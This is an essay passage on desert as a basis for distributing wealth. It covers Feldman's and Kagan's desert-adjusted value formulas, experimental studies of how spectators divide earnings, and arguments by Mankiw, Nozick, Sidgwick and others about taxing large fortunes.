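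## Counting desert among the things that make an outcome good

Suppose an oil executive gets an extra $100,000 only because the price of oil rose, and doesn't deserve it. A utilitarian wouldn't object to the payment just because it is undeserved. She would ask only whether the money could do more good elsewhere and whether paying it encourages useful work. Sidgwick kept desert within utilitarianism by making it mean the usefulness of rewarding people. Consequentialists have another option, because consequentialism doesn't specify what makes outcomes good. They can hold that an outcome is better, other things being equal, if people get what they deserve, and that we should bring about the best outcome we can.

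Fred Feldman proposed a theory of this kind in the 1990s to answer Rawls's charge that utilitarians care about total well-being and not about who gets it. If Smith and Jones each deserve 25 units of well-being, a utilitarian is indifferent between giving them 25 each and giving Smith 50 and Jones nothing. Diminishing marginal utility doesn't give the utilitarian a reason to prefer the equal split, because it concerns how much well-being people get from money, and these units already measure well-being.

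Feldman (1997), in *Adjusting utility for justice*, describes a starker case. The Haves have always lived pleasantly on goods they stole from the Have Nots, whom they treat cruelly. The Have Nots have suffered all their lives and are decent to everyone. You can give some extra goods to either group, and either choice will produce the same amount of pleasure. Utilitarianism implies that it doesn't matter which group you choose. Feldman's solution was to adjust the value of each pleasure or pain according to how much the recipient deserves it. According to Arrhenius, in *Desert as Fit*, Feldman thought that what someone deserves could depend on how much pleasure she has already had, her moral worth, her efforts, and her rights and legitimate claims, among other things. The Have Nots do better on each of these, though rights and legitimate claims are closer to entitlement than to desert.

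### Two formulas

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two simple ways to adjust the value of an outcome for desert. Both add up what each person contributes to that value. The first calculates a person's contribution by multiplying the well-being she has by the well-being she deserves. The second takes the well-being she has and subtracts the difference between that and what she deserves, whether she has too much or too little.

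Suppose the founder deserves 60 units of well-being and has 100, while the nurse deserves 30 and has 10. A tax would lower the founder's well-being by 20 units and raise the nurse's by 20.

| | Founder | Nurse | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplier, before the tax | 100 × 60 = 6,000 | 10 × 30 = 300 | 6,300 |
| Multiplier, after the tax | 80 × 60 = 4,800 | 30 × 30 = 900 | 5,700 |
| Fit, before the tax | 100 − 40 = 60 | 10 − 20 = −10 | 50 |
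| Fit, after the tax | 80 − 20 = 60 | 30 − 0 = 30 | 90 |

The multiplier gives a sensible answer when neither person has anything and we can help only one of them, because it favours the more deserving. But it still favours her however much she has. In this case it implies that the tax makes things worse, and that any spare well-being should go to the founder, who already has far more than she deserves.

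The fit formula avoids this. Below the level a person deserves, each extra unit counts twice, once as well-being and once for bringing her closer to what she deserves. Above that level, the extra well-being and the worse fit cancel out. The founder therefore contributes 60 whether she has 60 units or 100, and the tax doesn't reduce her contribution unless it leaves her with less than 60.

Feldman seems to have wanted desert to affect an outcome's value in two ways. He wrote that positive desert makes pleasure more valuable, which suggests that desert multiplies the value of pleasure. But he also gave a value of −49 to the life of someone who deserves 100 units of pleasure and gets one, which makes sense only if a mismatch between what people deserve and what they get counts against an outcome. In *Ambiguities in Feldman's Desert-adjusted Values*, Persson (1997) distinguishes the two ideas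 and argues that they fail both separately and together.

The simple fit formula also fails to favor equal shares for equally deserving people. Suppose two nurses each deserve 30 units and there are only 20 to share. The total value is −20 whether each gets 10 or one gets all 20, although nothing about the nurses justifies treating them differently. Arrhenius solves this by making each unit matter more the further a person is from what she deserves. One way to do this is to subtract a tenth of the *square* of the distance, which makes the equal split worth −60 and the unequal one −80. Arrhenius proves that, under his conditions, equal shares are always best for equally deserving people when the total is fixed. When both have less than they deserve, this is because moving a unit from the better-off nurse to the worse-off one leaves total well-being the same and improves the worse-off nurse's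 fit by more than it worsens the other's.

He also thinks proportions matter. Someone who has one of the two units she deserves seems to have a stronger claim to another unit than someone who has 99 of the 100 she deserves. Both versions of the fit formula treat these two people alike.

### Kagan's mountains

The most detailed theory of this kind comes from the philosopher Shelly Kagan. His lecture *The Geometry of Desert* (2005) starts with a factory explosion that injures two workers, Amos and Boris. There is only one dose of painkiller. If Boris's negligence caused the explosion, most people would give the dose to Amos. We could express this with a multiplier, counting each unit of Boris's well-being as only 0.8 of a unit.

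Some people think that a sufficiently wicked person deserves to suffer, which would require a negative multiplier. But then the more he suffered, the better things would be, without limit. Even people who believe in deserved suffering think that at some point he has suffered enough. Kagan concludes that value from the standpoint of desert must peak at the level of well-being a person deserves and fall off on either side, so that each person's graph of value against well-being looks like a mountain. Kagan thinks this also holds for people who deserve to be happy, so they can be happier than is ideal.

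The two sides of a mountain can differ in steepness. If either a saint or a sinner has to end up ten units of well-being short of what they deserve, Kagan thinks it is better that the sinner does. If one of them has to get ten units too many, he thinks it is better that the saint does. The more deserving someone is, the steeper the side that represents having too little and the gentler the side that represents having too much. Kagan calls this *bell motion*, because the mountains swing like a bell as we move from vicious people to virtuous ones. If the founder deserves more than the nurse, bell motion implies that leaving the founder ten units short is worse than leaving the nurse ten units short, and that giving the founder ten units too many is less bad than giving the nurse ten too many.

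In *The Geometry of Desert*, a review of Kagan's 2012 book of the same name, Hurka (2014) objects to what Kagan's view implies about punishment. On the version Kagan prefers, punishing a very vicious person too much is hardly bad, and punishing him too little is worse. Many people believe the opposite, that excessive punishment is the greater injustice even when the criminal is wicked.

Kagan treats comparative desert separately. Suppose Bertha is far more virtuous than Alfred and has exactly what she deserves, but Alfred has even more, and we can't change his position. Giving Bertha more would give her more than she deserves, yet there seems to be some reason to do it, since she deserves to be better off than he is.

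The traditional view is that people's shares should stand in the same ratio as their deserts. Kagan rejects this view. He objects that if Alfred deserves −10 and gets −5, and Bertha deserves 20, keeping the ratio requires giving her 10, so she gets less than she deserves because a vicious man got more than he deserves. The ratio also gives no guidance when one person deserves nothing and has nothing, because any amount for the other person then satisfies it. Smilansky, reviewing Kagan's *The Geometry of Desert* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, replies that we don't give up long division just because we can't divide by zero, and that proportionality is too important in ethics to abandon for such technical reasons.

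Instead of comparing ratios, Kagan proposes that everyone should be the same vertical distance below their own peak, and on the same side of it. Suppose the nurse can get only 10 of the 30 units she deserves, and each missing unit lowers the value of the outcome by one in her case and by two in the founder's. The nurse is then 20 below her peak. The founder should also be 20 below hers, so she should have 50 of the 60 units she deserves. She would be five times as well off as the nurse while deserving only twice as much. Hurka describes a similar case with a ratio of nine to one, and expects anyone attracted to proportionality to object to it. Kagan's view of comparative desert can therefore justify more inequality than proportionality would.

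### What follows for large fortunes

All these units measure well-being, so we have to convert a deserved level of well-being into money before we can apply it to a fortune. Suppose that well-being rises by 10 units whenever someone's wealth doubles, and that the founder has her 100 units because she owns $60 million. She would have the 60 units she deserves with $3.75 million. The nurse would have 10 units with about $117,000 and 30 with about $469,000. Leaving incentives aside, the simple fit formula implies that the government could take $56.25 million from the founder without making the outcome worse. That would be enough to bring 160 such nurses up to the well-being they deserve.

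The same formula can justify a fortune just as strongly. If the founder deserves 120 units and has 100, while the nurse deserves 10 and has 10, the 20-unit tax lowers the total from 90 to 50. Even a tax that cost the founder one unit and gave the nurse five, which a utilitarian would support, would make things worse, because the nurse already has what she deserves and the extra units would add nothing to the total.

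Desert-adjusted theories also distinguish the founder from the heir, which the formula for the top tax rate could not do. Suppose each has 100 units, but the founder deserves 60 and the heir deserves 30. The government can then take 40 from the founder and 70 from the heir before the outcome gets worse.

Kershnar's defence of capitalists' profits relies on the idea that an outcome is better when people get what they deserve. He argues that markets achieve this better than socialism does. But even if a capitalist's profits match her contribution in dollars, the last $50 million may add very little to her well-being.

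Kagan has argued that desert should replace equality as an ideal. Weber's *Should Desert Replace Equality?* describes Kagan's main example, in which a sinner has more than he deserves and a saint has less than she deserves, but the saint is still better off. If we can help only one of them, equality favours the sinner, but Kagan thinks we have no reason to favour him. He also argues that desert can explain many of the cases that seem to support equality, since the worse-off person may have less than she deserves.

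Counting desert among the things that make an outcome good wouldn't necessarily lead to large inequalities. Weber points out that if people differ little in what they deserve, giving them what they deserve will make them nearly equal. How much they differ depends on how much of their effort and success is up to them. Weber thinks it is too early to give up equality as a separate value.

### Where the deserved levels come from

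The obvious objection is that the 60 and the 30 are invented. Kagan assumes that virtue makes people deserving, but calls it a placeholder for whatever the correct desert base is. If that base is effort, the founder may deserve $1.4 million. If it is contribution, she may deserve all $60 million, or more. The formulas don't determine which base is correct, yet most of the argument about her fortune depends on it. Smilansky adds that people probably deserve something within a range, and that a single point on a graph is misleadingly exact.

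The formula itself is also hard to choose. In *How to Adjust Utility for Desert* (2012), Skow complains of "an embarrassment of riches" because too many formulas fit the same general ideas about desert, though he goes on to defend one of them.

It also isn't clear that people deserve a *level of well-being* for their work. The nurse may deserve an extra $8 an hour for working nights, but we can't infer from that how well her life as a whole should go. Weber reports Elizabeth Anderson's view that desert makes sense only in narrow settings such as competitions for prizes. Most theories of this kind leave out anything deserved that doesn't affect well-being. If a partner cheats the founder out of $1,000 and she is too rich for it to affect her well-being, then on these theories her loss isn't bad, although she may have deserved the money.

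Counting desert may also make the theory circular. What people deserve seems to depend on how well they meet their moral requirements. But if desert affects which outcomes are best, it also affects what morality requires. Whether the founder ought to give away half her fortune could then depend on how much she deserves, which could depend on whether she does what she ought to do. Kagan argued in 2006 against the view that desert depends on meeting moral requirements. Skow (2012), in *A Solution to the Problem of Indeterminate Desert*, replies that a consequentialist can keep this view if she formulates her theory carefully.

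### Too much of a good thing

Kagan's mountains imply that burning part of an undeserved fortune can improve matters from the standpoint of desert, even if nobody else gains. He can reply that the founder's lost well-being also counts, so the burning needn't make the outcome better overall. But with the squared version of the fit formula, it sometimes would. The founder contributes −60 to the total when she has 100 units of well-being and 40 when she has 80, so destroying 20 units raises the total by 100. Squaring, which secured equal shares for the two nurses, also makes her surplus count as a serious evil.

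This conflicts with the *Pareto principle*, that an outcome is better if it is better for someone and worse for nobody. In *Justice, Claims and Prioritarianism*, Adler (2016) thinks that justice should respect Pareto principles and that giving priority to the more deserving is incompatible with them. He concludes that Rawls was right to separate distributive justice from desert.

A defender of desert could instead flatten the far side of the mountain, at least for people who deserve to be happy, so that happiness beyond what they deserve makes an outcome no worse. Kagan mentions this possibility without pursuing it, and Smilansky doubts that any amount of happiness for a virtuous person is morally objectionable. The founder's surplus would then not be bad in itself, but it would do no good in terms of desert, while the nurse would still lack what she deserved. This seems more plausible than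 counting the surplus as bad, and it is enough to support taxing the founder for the nurse's benefit.

The simple fit formula can justify such a tax even on a founder who has exactly what she deserves. Suppose she has 60 units, and taking 20 would raise two nurses from 10 units to the 30 they each deserve. On this formula, her contribution falls by 40 and theirs rises by 80, so the government should take the 20 units. Her desert counts in the calculation, but only as much as the nurses' desert does. To argue that it gives her a claim against the government, she needs something like Ross's view that we have a duty to give people what they deserve, even when breaking it would produce a better outcome.

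## What people mean when they say it

Miller's main complaint about Sidgwick was that "useful to reward" isn't what people ordinarily mean by "deserving", and he argued this from examples. Asking people directly may not help much, because someone who says the founder deserves her fortune may never have had to choose between the incentive, entitlement and desert readings. Economists have instead given people real money to divide in situations where these readings imply different divisions.

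### Six dollars between two workers

For *Cutthroat capitalism versus cuddly socialism*, Almås, Cappelen and Tungodden hired 1,334 people online to do short tasks and then matched them in pairs. In each pair, one worker initially got $6 and the other got nothing. A thousand Americans and a thousand Norwegians, broadly representative of the adults in their countries, acted as spectators. Each could leave one pair's money as it was or move some or all of it from one worker to the other.

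The researchers assigned the spectators at random to one of three situations. In the first, a lottery had decided who got the $6. In the second, the $6 had gone to the more productive worker. In the third, a lottery had again decided, but any transfer took $2 from the lucky worker for every $1 the other gained, so an equal split left them with $2 each.

Performance made a large difference. According to figures in *Attitudes to inequality*, a later review by the same team (Almås, Cappelen and colleagues, 2022), Americans left a gap between the two workers about $1.20 wider on average when the $6 had gone to the better worker than when it had gone to the lottery winner. For Norwegians, the gap was about $0.90 wider. Making redistribution wasteful had almost no effect in either country.

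These results are hard to explain on the incentive reading. The spectators knew that the workers had not been told about the payment before they did the tasks, so the prospect of $6 could not have made anyone work harder. They also knew that the workers would never find out who had initially received the money. A utilitarian would have had no reason to treat the better worker differently from the lottery winner, and should have cared more about the waste. Diminishing marginal utility matters little when the sum is only $6, so destroying $2 to make two strangers' shares equal does little good.

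A follower of Sidgwick could reply that the spectators were applying a habit from ordinary jobs, where paying for performance encourages it. That may be true, and it fits Jefferson's view that people can take part in a useful practice without thinking about its effects. But even if this explains why people came to care about past performance, it doesn't show that they mean something else when they say that performance deserves a reward.

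The entitlement reading can't explain the difference either, since the $6 went where the researchers' rule sent it in both cases. Someone who cared only about the rules would have left the money alone each time. Some spectators probably did think this way, and the researchers call them libertarians. They distinguish three views:

| View | $6 went to the lottery winner | $6 went to the better worker |
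|---|---|---|
| Egalitarian | Split equally | Split equally |
| Meritocratic | Split equally | Leave the better worker with more |
| Libertarian | Leave it alone | Leave it alone |

Each spectator saw only one situation, so the researchers had to estimate how common each view was by comparing groups. They calculated the share of meritocrats by subtracting the share of spectators who favoured the lucky worker from the share who favoured the better worker. This gave 37.5% in the United States and 42.5% in Norway. The main difference between the countries was that the United States had more libertarians and Norway had more egalitarians.

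Meritocrats come closest to the desert reading and libertarians to the entitlement reading, but the match is rough. In *Just Cheap Talk?*, Hufe and Weishaar (2025) found that most people take positions in between, and that high stakes make little difference to the views people express. Cappelen, de Haan and Tungodden add that meritocrats who misjudge limited evidence can appear to hold a different view. For example, a meritocrat who ignores a sign that one worker did better will split the money equally, as an egalitarian would.

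The experiment also gives little evidence about the desert base, because the spectators didn't know whether the better worker had tried harder, had more talent or simply produced more.

### Sixty countries

The same team, with Erik Sørensen, then ran a similar experiment with more than 65,000 people in 60 countries. *Fairness Across the World* (Almås, Cappelen and colleagues, 2025) reports the results and appeared in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in September 2026. Across the world, the source of an inequality mattered much more to people than the cost of removing it. According to the early results in the 2022 review, the cost made people accept more inequality in only about a third of the countries. Almås and colleagues suggest that, if this holds up, much of what economists write about optimal taxes does not address what most people care about.

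Countries disagreed mostly about luck. The meritocratic view was most common in the West, and more common in richer countries generally. AlphaGalileo's *Luck or merit?* reports that majorities in China and India opposed redistributing gains that came from chance. In an interview for Science Norway's *Which inequalities do people think are okay?*, Tungodden said that spectators in Norway left the least inequality of any country and spectators in China the most. Urban (2025), in *Fair or Unfair?*, describes a similar pattern in an experiment with over 6,000 adults, in which Norwegians were far more inclined than people in Shanghai to equalise two children's rewards.

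People in China and India may not favour the entitlement reading, even if their choices seem to fit it. Tungodden points out that "luck" may not mean the same thing everywhere, and that in some cultures everything that happens has a meaning. A spectator who thinks this way might leave the money with the lottery winner because she thinks it was meant for him, which is closer to the desert reading than to respect for the rules of a lottery.

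Some Westerners also think people can have a claim to money they owe to luck. Matthew Weinzierl, who worked out the height tax with Mankiw, reported in 2017 that a large share of American survey respondents would not fully equalise incomes that differ because of inborn luck. Many of them preferred, like Mankiw, to tax people according to how much they benefit from government.

Also in 2017, the psychologists Christina Starmans, Mark Sheskin and Paul Bloom argued that people who seem to dislike inequality mostly dislike unfairness. People in laboratory studies often choose equal shares, but usually nothing in those studies distinguishes the recipients. Almås and colleagues make the same point about experiments with money that nobody has earned, which a meritocrat would also divide equally. The six-dollar experiment supports this argument about many people, but not about the egalitarians, who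 split the money equally even when one worker had done better.

### Luck that affects how hard people work

Most of these experiments separate luck from performance, but luck also affects how hard people try. This was the second premise of the argument against desert that many readers found in Rawls. *Shallow Meritocracy* (Andre 2023) tested whether people take this effect of luck into account.

He hired workers to look up email addresses, and a lottery decided whether each earned 50 cents or 10 cents per address. The higher rate made people work much harder. They completed about 17 tasks on average, compared with five for those on the low rate. In the main experiment, 653 Americans decided how to split the earnings of two workers, one on each rate. Half were told that both workers had chosen how much to do before learning their rates. The other half were told that the workers had known their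 rates from the start, so the high rate had encouraged one and the low rate had discouraged the other.

Spectators corrected for the unequal rates. When both workers had completed 25 tasks, for instance, the one on the low rate had earned $2.50 of the $15 total. Spectators who thought neither worker had known his rate raised this to about $6 on average. But they gave the worker on the low rate nothing extra for having been discouraged by it. Across all the cases, he received 44.1% of the money when he hadn't known his rate and 43.6% when he had. The sample was large enough to rule out even an extra 1% of the money for discouragement.

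The spectators knew that the pay rate affected how much workers did. They estimated that workers did 3.46 times as much for the high rate as for the low one, close to the true figure of 3.33. In a further experiment with 945 people, Andre told some of them what the unlucky worker would have done for 50 cents. They gave him almost 10 percentage points more when they learned he would have matched his partner than when they learned he would have done no more than he did. Some people therefore want to correct for circumstances but won't do so based on a guess.

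Others don't want to correct for circumstances at all. Andre estimates that 40% of Americans would reward people for what they actually did, even knowing that circumstances had discouraged them, while 28% would reward what each would have done in equal circumstances. One spectator in the first group reported that they "went with what was. Not what could've been." These two groups are both meritocrats, and the rest were libertarians (about 16%) and egalitarians (about 15%). Meritocrats therefore total about 68%, much more than the 37.5% in the six-dollar experiment. Andre attributes the difference to telling spectators exactly how much each worker had done.

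Many people thus seem to agree with Miller that someone can deserve a reward for effort even if luck led her to make it. They treat luck as a reason to redistribute when it makes two people's pay differ for the same work, but much less often when it makes their work differ. This may depend on the kind of luck. *They Never Had a Chance* (Dong, Huang and Lien, 2022) found that judgements of merit depend on what caused a difference in performance, and Andre found that people corrected more for unequal circumstances when these had arisen unfairly.

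One of Andre's smaller experiments is relevant to Feinberg's view that income can be deserved only as compensation for burdens. If people reward effort because it is unpleasant, they should reward it more when the workers found the task tedious than when they found it entertaining. The 802 participants showed no sign of doing this. People seem to think the nurse deserves pay for her work even if she enjoys it.

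### From six dollars to a fortune

Andre also asked about a case closer to the founder's. Two software developers dream of starting a company. One inherited enough money to fail several times without going broke, so he took the risk and now earns $200,000 a year. The other could not afford to fail, so he took a job and now earns $50,000. On average, respondents would have given the employee $84,000, about a third of the combined income. The average rose only to about $91,000 when respondents were told that he would also have started a company if he had inherited the money. In a separate survey, 74% of those who judged this case called the unequal circumstances unfair, but 67% called the resulting difference in income fair.

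Some people seem to think that desert can be inherited. In *Inherited Inequality and the Dilemma of Meritocracy*, Freyer and Günther (2023) asked American spectators to divide money between people who had not worked but had benefited from a friend's work. Andre summarises the result as people being rewarded for other people's efforts. This conflicts with the usual philosophical view that what parents did can't make their heirs deserve a fortune. Meritocrats face a dilemma, because taking the money from the recipient also undoes what the friend's work achieved.

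People seem to distinguish between deserving an inheritance and being entitled to it. *Intuition about Justice*, a review of research on what people think is fair, reports that people generally consider inheritances undeserved, yet taxes on them are very unpopular. In *The ‘Deserving’ Rich?*, Karen Rowlingson and Stuart Connor describe British focus groups whose members tended to assume that the rich had worked hard, but thought that heirs were also entitled to keep their money.

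Rowlingson and Connor discuss arguments from merit, incentives and character. The argument from merit has broad public support, but incomes correspond poorly to how hard people work. In Britain in 2003, 19% of managers and senior professionals worked more than 45 hours a week, compared with 15% of process, plant and machine operatives, yet the managers earned twice as much.

The public also supports much smaller inequalities than the market produces. In 1999, British respondents thought company directors might deserve about six times as much as an unskilled worker. They believed directors earned 12 times as much, but the true figure was 43. If a cleaner earns $30,000 a year, six times as much is $180,000. Many of Andre's spectators divided money in proportion to each person's work, and by that standard the founder deserves less than twice as much as the nurse. Anyone who appeals to common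 opinion to defend the founder's $60 million therefore has to explain why we should accept the public's support for unequal rewards but ignore the limits it sets on them.

Arguments from character are the most puzzling, because it isn't obvious why generosity should make someone deserve money she already has. Columbia Business School's *Do Wealthy People Deserve to Be Rich?* (2020) describes nine studies by Shai Davidai and Juliana Black that suggest an answer. When rich people gave generously to charity instead of buying luxuries, observers were more likely to think that hard work and competence had made them rich. On this account, people think that someone has to work hard to deserve her money, and they treat generosity only as evidence that she did. If the heir gave $5 million to a hospital, some people might conclude that he had worked for his fortune.

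The opposite inference is common too. *Global evidence on the selfish rich inequality hypothesis* (Almås, Cappelen and colleagues, 2022) surveyed more than 26,000 people in 60 countries and found a strong belief that the rich are richer than the poor because they have been more selfish. A founder whom people suspect of selfishness may gain a lot from a visible donation.

Davidai concludes that people may be asking the wrong question, and that we should ask how society can most benefit the most people. That would replace desert with something like Sidgwick's question. But Davidai's studies show only that people are bad at telling who worked hard, which is no better a reason to give up desert than Sidgwick's doubts about measuring it.

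### Common opinion as evidence

Sidgwick and Rawls both thought that a theory of justice has to fit what people believe about justice, at least to some extent. Miller gives two reasons. First, a theory that departs too far from how people use the word "justice" is no longer about justice. Sidgwick wrote that a definition may "clip the ragged edge of common usage" but must not cut out any considerable part of it. Second, people won't follow a theory that conflicts radically with their sense of what is just.

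In experiments, past performance had a large effect when no incentive was at stake, which is strong evidence against defining what people mean in terms of incentives. Surveys also suggest that a government would have trouble explaining why it taxed a hard-working founder and an idle heir in exactly the same way.

It is less clear what the findings show about what people really deserve. Neither Sidgwick nor Rawls proposed testing a theory against an opinion poll. Sidgwick wanted to begin with ordinary judgements, work out the general rules behind them, and then look for a higher principle to settle cases where the rules were vague or conflicted. Rawls wanted to adjust particular judgements and general principles to each other until they agreed, a state he called *reflective equilibrium*. He was firm in judging slavery unjust, so he would reject any theory that permitted it. But a weaker judgement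 may give way to a well-argued theory.

The spectators in these experiments meet some of the conditions for a considered judgement. They have no money at stake and usually know the relevant facts, but few have heard the arguments on the other side. Some of Andre's participants divided the money differently when they learned what a discouraged worker would otherwise have done. We don't know how many of the others would change their minds after discussing Rawls.

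We also don't know where the judgements come from. Spectators in unequal countries tend to accept more inequality, but the researchers can't tell whether people's views shape their institutions or people get used to what they have. In Norway, most fifth-graders are egalitarians, but from seventh grade onwards most are meritocrats. This is some evidence for the meritocratic view if the older children have learned to think more carefully about fairness, but hardly any if they changed their views because schools had begun to grade them. Personal experience also matters, as in an experiment cited by Almås and colleagues in which people who had lost a tournament later gave more to other losers.

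Disagreement between countries also raises the question of whose judgements count. Sidgwick appealed to the moral opinions of "our own age and civilisation". In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls wrote that only the views of the author and the reader count for the purposes of the book. On either approach, a Norwegian and a Chinese reader could each reach a stable set of beliefs and still disagree about whether a lottery winner should share the money.

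A utilitarian has another way to accept the findings. Sidgwick thought it might be best for most people to keep following common-sense morality, even if philosophers knew that utilitarianism was its real basis. He could therefore let the public believe that good work deserves a reward, because the belief is useful. Rawls couldn't do this, because he wanted citizens to know and accept the principles that govern their society. It is also uncomfortable for anyone who uses the word "deserve" in public debate, since they would be telling voters that the founder deserves her money while privately believing only that it is useful for voters to think so.

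Common opinion is probably better evidence for the principle that good work deserves some reward than for the claim that any particular rich person deserves her fortune. People in many countries accept the principle when they know exactly who did what. Their opinions about a particular rich person also depend on how she got rich, and most of them can only guess that from things like her donations to charity.

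## Whether the desert defence survives without an appeal to consequences

Many of the spectators gave more money to the better worker when no incentive was at stake. Showing that utilitarianism is false isn't enough to defend that judgement, because whether only consequences matter is a separate question from whether desert has weight of its own in the distribution of wealth. Six writers on economic justice cover every combination of answers to the two questions.

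| | Desert has weight of its own | Desert has no weight of its own |
|---|---|---|
| **Only consequences matter** | Feldman | Sidgwick |
| **Other things matter too** | Miller, Mankiw | Rawls, Nozick |

Someone who gives up consequentialism can justify inequality with or without appealing to desert. Mankiw moves straight to desert. He argues that most Americans would reject both a large tax for the world's poor and a tax on height, infers that our moral intuitions aren't fundamentally utilitarian, and proposes that people should get what they deserve. But Nozick would also reject both taxes, for a reason that has nothing to do with desert. Mankiw's kidney example fits Nozick's view even better, because people have a right to keep two healthy kidneys that they did nothing to deserve. If the founder's income is like her kidneys, she may keep it whether or not she deserves it.

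Mankiw believes that Nozick had the Just Deserts Theory in mind. But in the passage Mankiw quotes, Nozick writes that people get their holdings from others "in exchange for something, or as a gift". A gift needn't reflect any contribution by its recipient. An heir's fortune can therefore be just on Nozick's theory, but Mankiw's requires a contribution, and it is hard to see what the heir contributed.

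Defending consequentialism doesn't refute desert either. Someone could answer all of Mankiw's objections and still agree with Feldman that an outcome is better when people get what they deserve.

### Counting benefits on one side only

People who defend large fortunes often start with the benefits to everyone else, then reject that kind of reasoning when it favours redistribution. The economist Deirdre McCloskey seems to do this in *Should we ban billionaires?*, an exchange with the philosopher Julian Baggini in the British magazine Prospect. Baggini argued that nobody could become a billionaire without "an obliging political and financial order", and that the case for restricting extreme wealth therefore seems strong. McCloskey replied that property rights are essential to the well-being of people at every income level, and that innovation has done more than redistribution for the world's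 poorest. She then objected that a limit on wealth depends on "an old utilitarian argument" for moving resources to wherever they add most to happiness. She wrote that the same logic would cut Baggini's own salary to $50 a day.

If well-being can justify protecting property, it is hard to see why it can't also justify taxing it. Utilitarianism also doesn't require redistributing until Baggini's salary falls to $50. McCloskey thinks heavy taxes kill innovation, and a utilitarian who agreed with her would stop redistributing long before that point.

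More charitably, she may mean only that a limit on wealth fails by its supporters' own standard, which wouldn't commit her to that standard. Or she may care that everyone gains, rather than about total happiness. But everyone also gains from a system with property rights and a 60% top tax rate, compared with having no property rights, so showing that property benefits everyone doesn't settle how much of it to tax.

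The same problem affects an argument in the Bush Center's *In defense of billionaires*, which cites Nordhaus's estimate that innovators keep about 2% of the value they create. Society clearly benefits from this. But if 1% would have been enough to get the same inventions, society would benefit even more by taxing away the other 1%.

We can test whether someone really relies on benefits by asking about a tax with no bad effects. Suppose the founder has retired, and a one-off tax of $10 million on her fortune would discourage nobody, because nobody foresaw it or expects another. The money would pay for operations on thousands of children. Someone who defends her fortune only by its benefits has to accept this tax, so anyone who still objects must have another reason for letting her keep the money. Mankiw is consistent here, since he says openly that very high tax rates are wrong "even ignoring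 any incentive effects".

### Do the poor deserve their poverty?

That consistency exposes Mankiw to a different objection. In *Do the rich deserve their wealth?* (2015), a blogger who writes as a democratic communist says that Mankiw is asking the wrong question. If everyone had as much as today's top 1%, some people wouldn't deserve it, but nobody would have reason to mind. The blogger thinks we should ask whether the poor deserve their poverty, and argues roughly as follows:

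1. People should get what they deserve, whatever the consequences.
2. Most rich people deserve their wealth.
3. If most rich people deserve their wealth, most poor people deserve their poverty.
4. Therefore, most poor people should stay poor, and it is wrong to relieve their poverty even if this costs nobody anything.

Suppose a cargo of tinned food washes up on a public beach and nobody wants it except a hungry family. The conclusion implies that it would be wrong to let them eat it. Hardly anyone believes that, so at least one of the premises must be false. The blogger would give up the idea of desert, except in the "trivial sense" that everyone deserves to be happy.

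The third premise is the weakest because it rests on a confusion between not deserving to have more and deserving not to have more. A girl who didn't enter a drawing competition doesn't deserve the prize, a box of paints, but if her grandmother buys her the same paints, she hasn't received something she deserved to go without. Similarly, a cleaner on $30,000 may have done nothing to deserve $40,000, but she has also done nothing to deserve being kept from it. To deserve poverty, she would need to have done something that makes poverty fitting, and most poor people, and certainly poor children, have done no such thing.

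Some kinds of desert do set an exact amount. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a student who does mediocre work deserves a C, and a teacher who gives him an A has made a mistake. If incomes were like grades, a cleaner who produced $30,000 of value should get no more than that, and the third premise would be true of her. Mankiw's wording, that compensation should be "congruent" with contribution, suggests this reading. But people use a grade to judge how good the work was, so a generous one misleads them. A $5,000 benefit on top of the cleaner's wages doesn't mislead anyone about the value of her work.

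A defender of the founder can therefore say that people should have at least what they deserve, but that it is no injustice if they have more. This is like redrawing Kagan's mountains, his graphs of desert, so that the value of an outcome no longer falls when someone has more than they deserve.

But the defender then has to give up some claims about comparative desert. Suppose he says that the founder deserves to have a thousand times as much as the nurse. If the nurse finds $10,000 on the beach, the founder now has less than she deserves, even though she has lost nothing, and it would be absurd for her to complain. The defender could avoid this by comparing only what people receive *for their work*. If two nurses do the same job for the same pay, and one also gets a disability benefit, the other can't claim to deserve the benefit too.

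The first premise is also too strong. The blogger takes Mankiw to hold that giving people what they deserve is "the highest moral imperative", but Mankiw allows that utility and incentives may enter into the analysis and says only that they are "the wrong place to start". Desert can matter even when respecting it does no good, without mattering more than any amount of good. Many people think that a drunk driver who crashes into a tree deserves his broken leg, and they still want the hospital to set it. Similarly, if a man deserves his poverty because he gambled away his savings, it may still be right to help him.

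Need is the obvious reason to help a poor person, and a few cases suggest that need can also make people deserving. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions an abandoned, ill child who may deserve medical care simply because she needs it. If need can make people deserving, relieving poverty can give them what they deserve. Otherwise, need is still a separate reason to relieve poverty, and desert has to be weighed against it.

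The blogger anticipates an answer like this and says it makes Mankiw's argument pointless, because people always appeal to desert to justify denying somebody something. That isn't always true, since a nurse who says she deserves a raise isn't trying to justify anyone's poverty. But the objection is more serious when the founder says she deserves her fortune, because she usually says it to resist a tax.

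### When relief costs money

Food on a beach is free, but people's taxes pay for most poverty relief. The two answers to the blogger's argument have different implications for those taxes.

If the founder's defender relies only on the idea that desert sets a floor, he can give her desert as much weight as he likes. He can then say that the hungry family may eat the food from the beach, but the government may not tax the founder to buy them more. This position is consistent but very harsh. If he says instead that need outweighs desert, he can let the government feed the family. But then need should also outweigh the founder's desert of money she would hardly miss, so her desert may be too weak to protect her fortune.

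Suppose 50,000 people in a country are each $5,000 a year short of a decent minimum, and the country has 100 founders with $60 million each. A tax on the founders to end the shortfall would have to raise $250 million a year, or $2.5 million from each. If their investments return 5%, each founder receives $3 million a year, so the tax takes five sixths of her returns and leaves her fortune intact. Someone who agrees that urgent need outweighs the founders' desert can't easily object to this tax, unless it would discourage useful work or there is a fairer way to raise the money.

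Desert of moderate weight could still make a difference in two ways. First, once nobody is poor, the government might want another $250 million from the founders to raise the pensions of people who are already comfortable. A utilitarian would approve if the pensioners gained slightly more well-being than the founders lost, but someone who gives desert moderate weight could refuse. Second, if the country has rich heirs as well as rich founders, desert could be a reason to tax the heirs first. Neither effect depends on incentives, but they give the founder a secure claim only after the government has met more urgent needs, and there may be many of those, especially if needs in other countries count.

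Mankiw tries to avoid the conflict by arguing that taxes for the poor benefit the people who pay them. Suppose a thousand well-off people would each give up $50 to see a poor family receive $10,000. None of them will pay the whole $10,000 for a satisfaction worth $50, and each would prefer to let the others pay. If the government takes $10 from each of them, the family gets its $10,000 and every taxpayer is $40 better off by her own standards. In Mankiw's words, public programmes solve "the free-rider problem among the altruistic well-to-do". He thinks this altruism also explains why Americans support aid at home more than aid abroad, since they care more about their neighbours.

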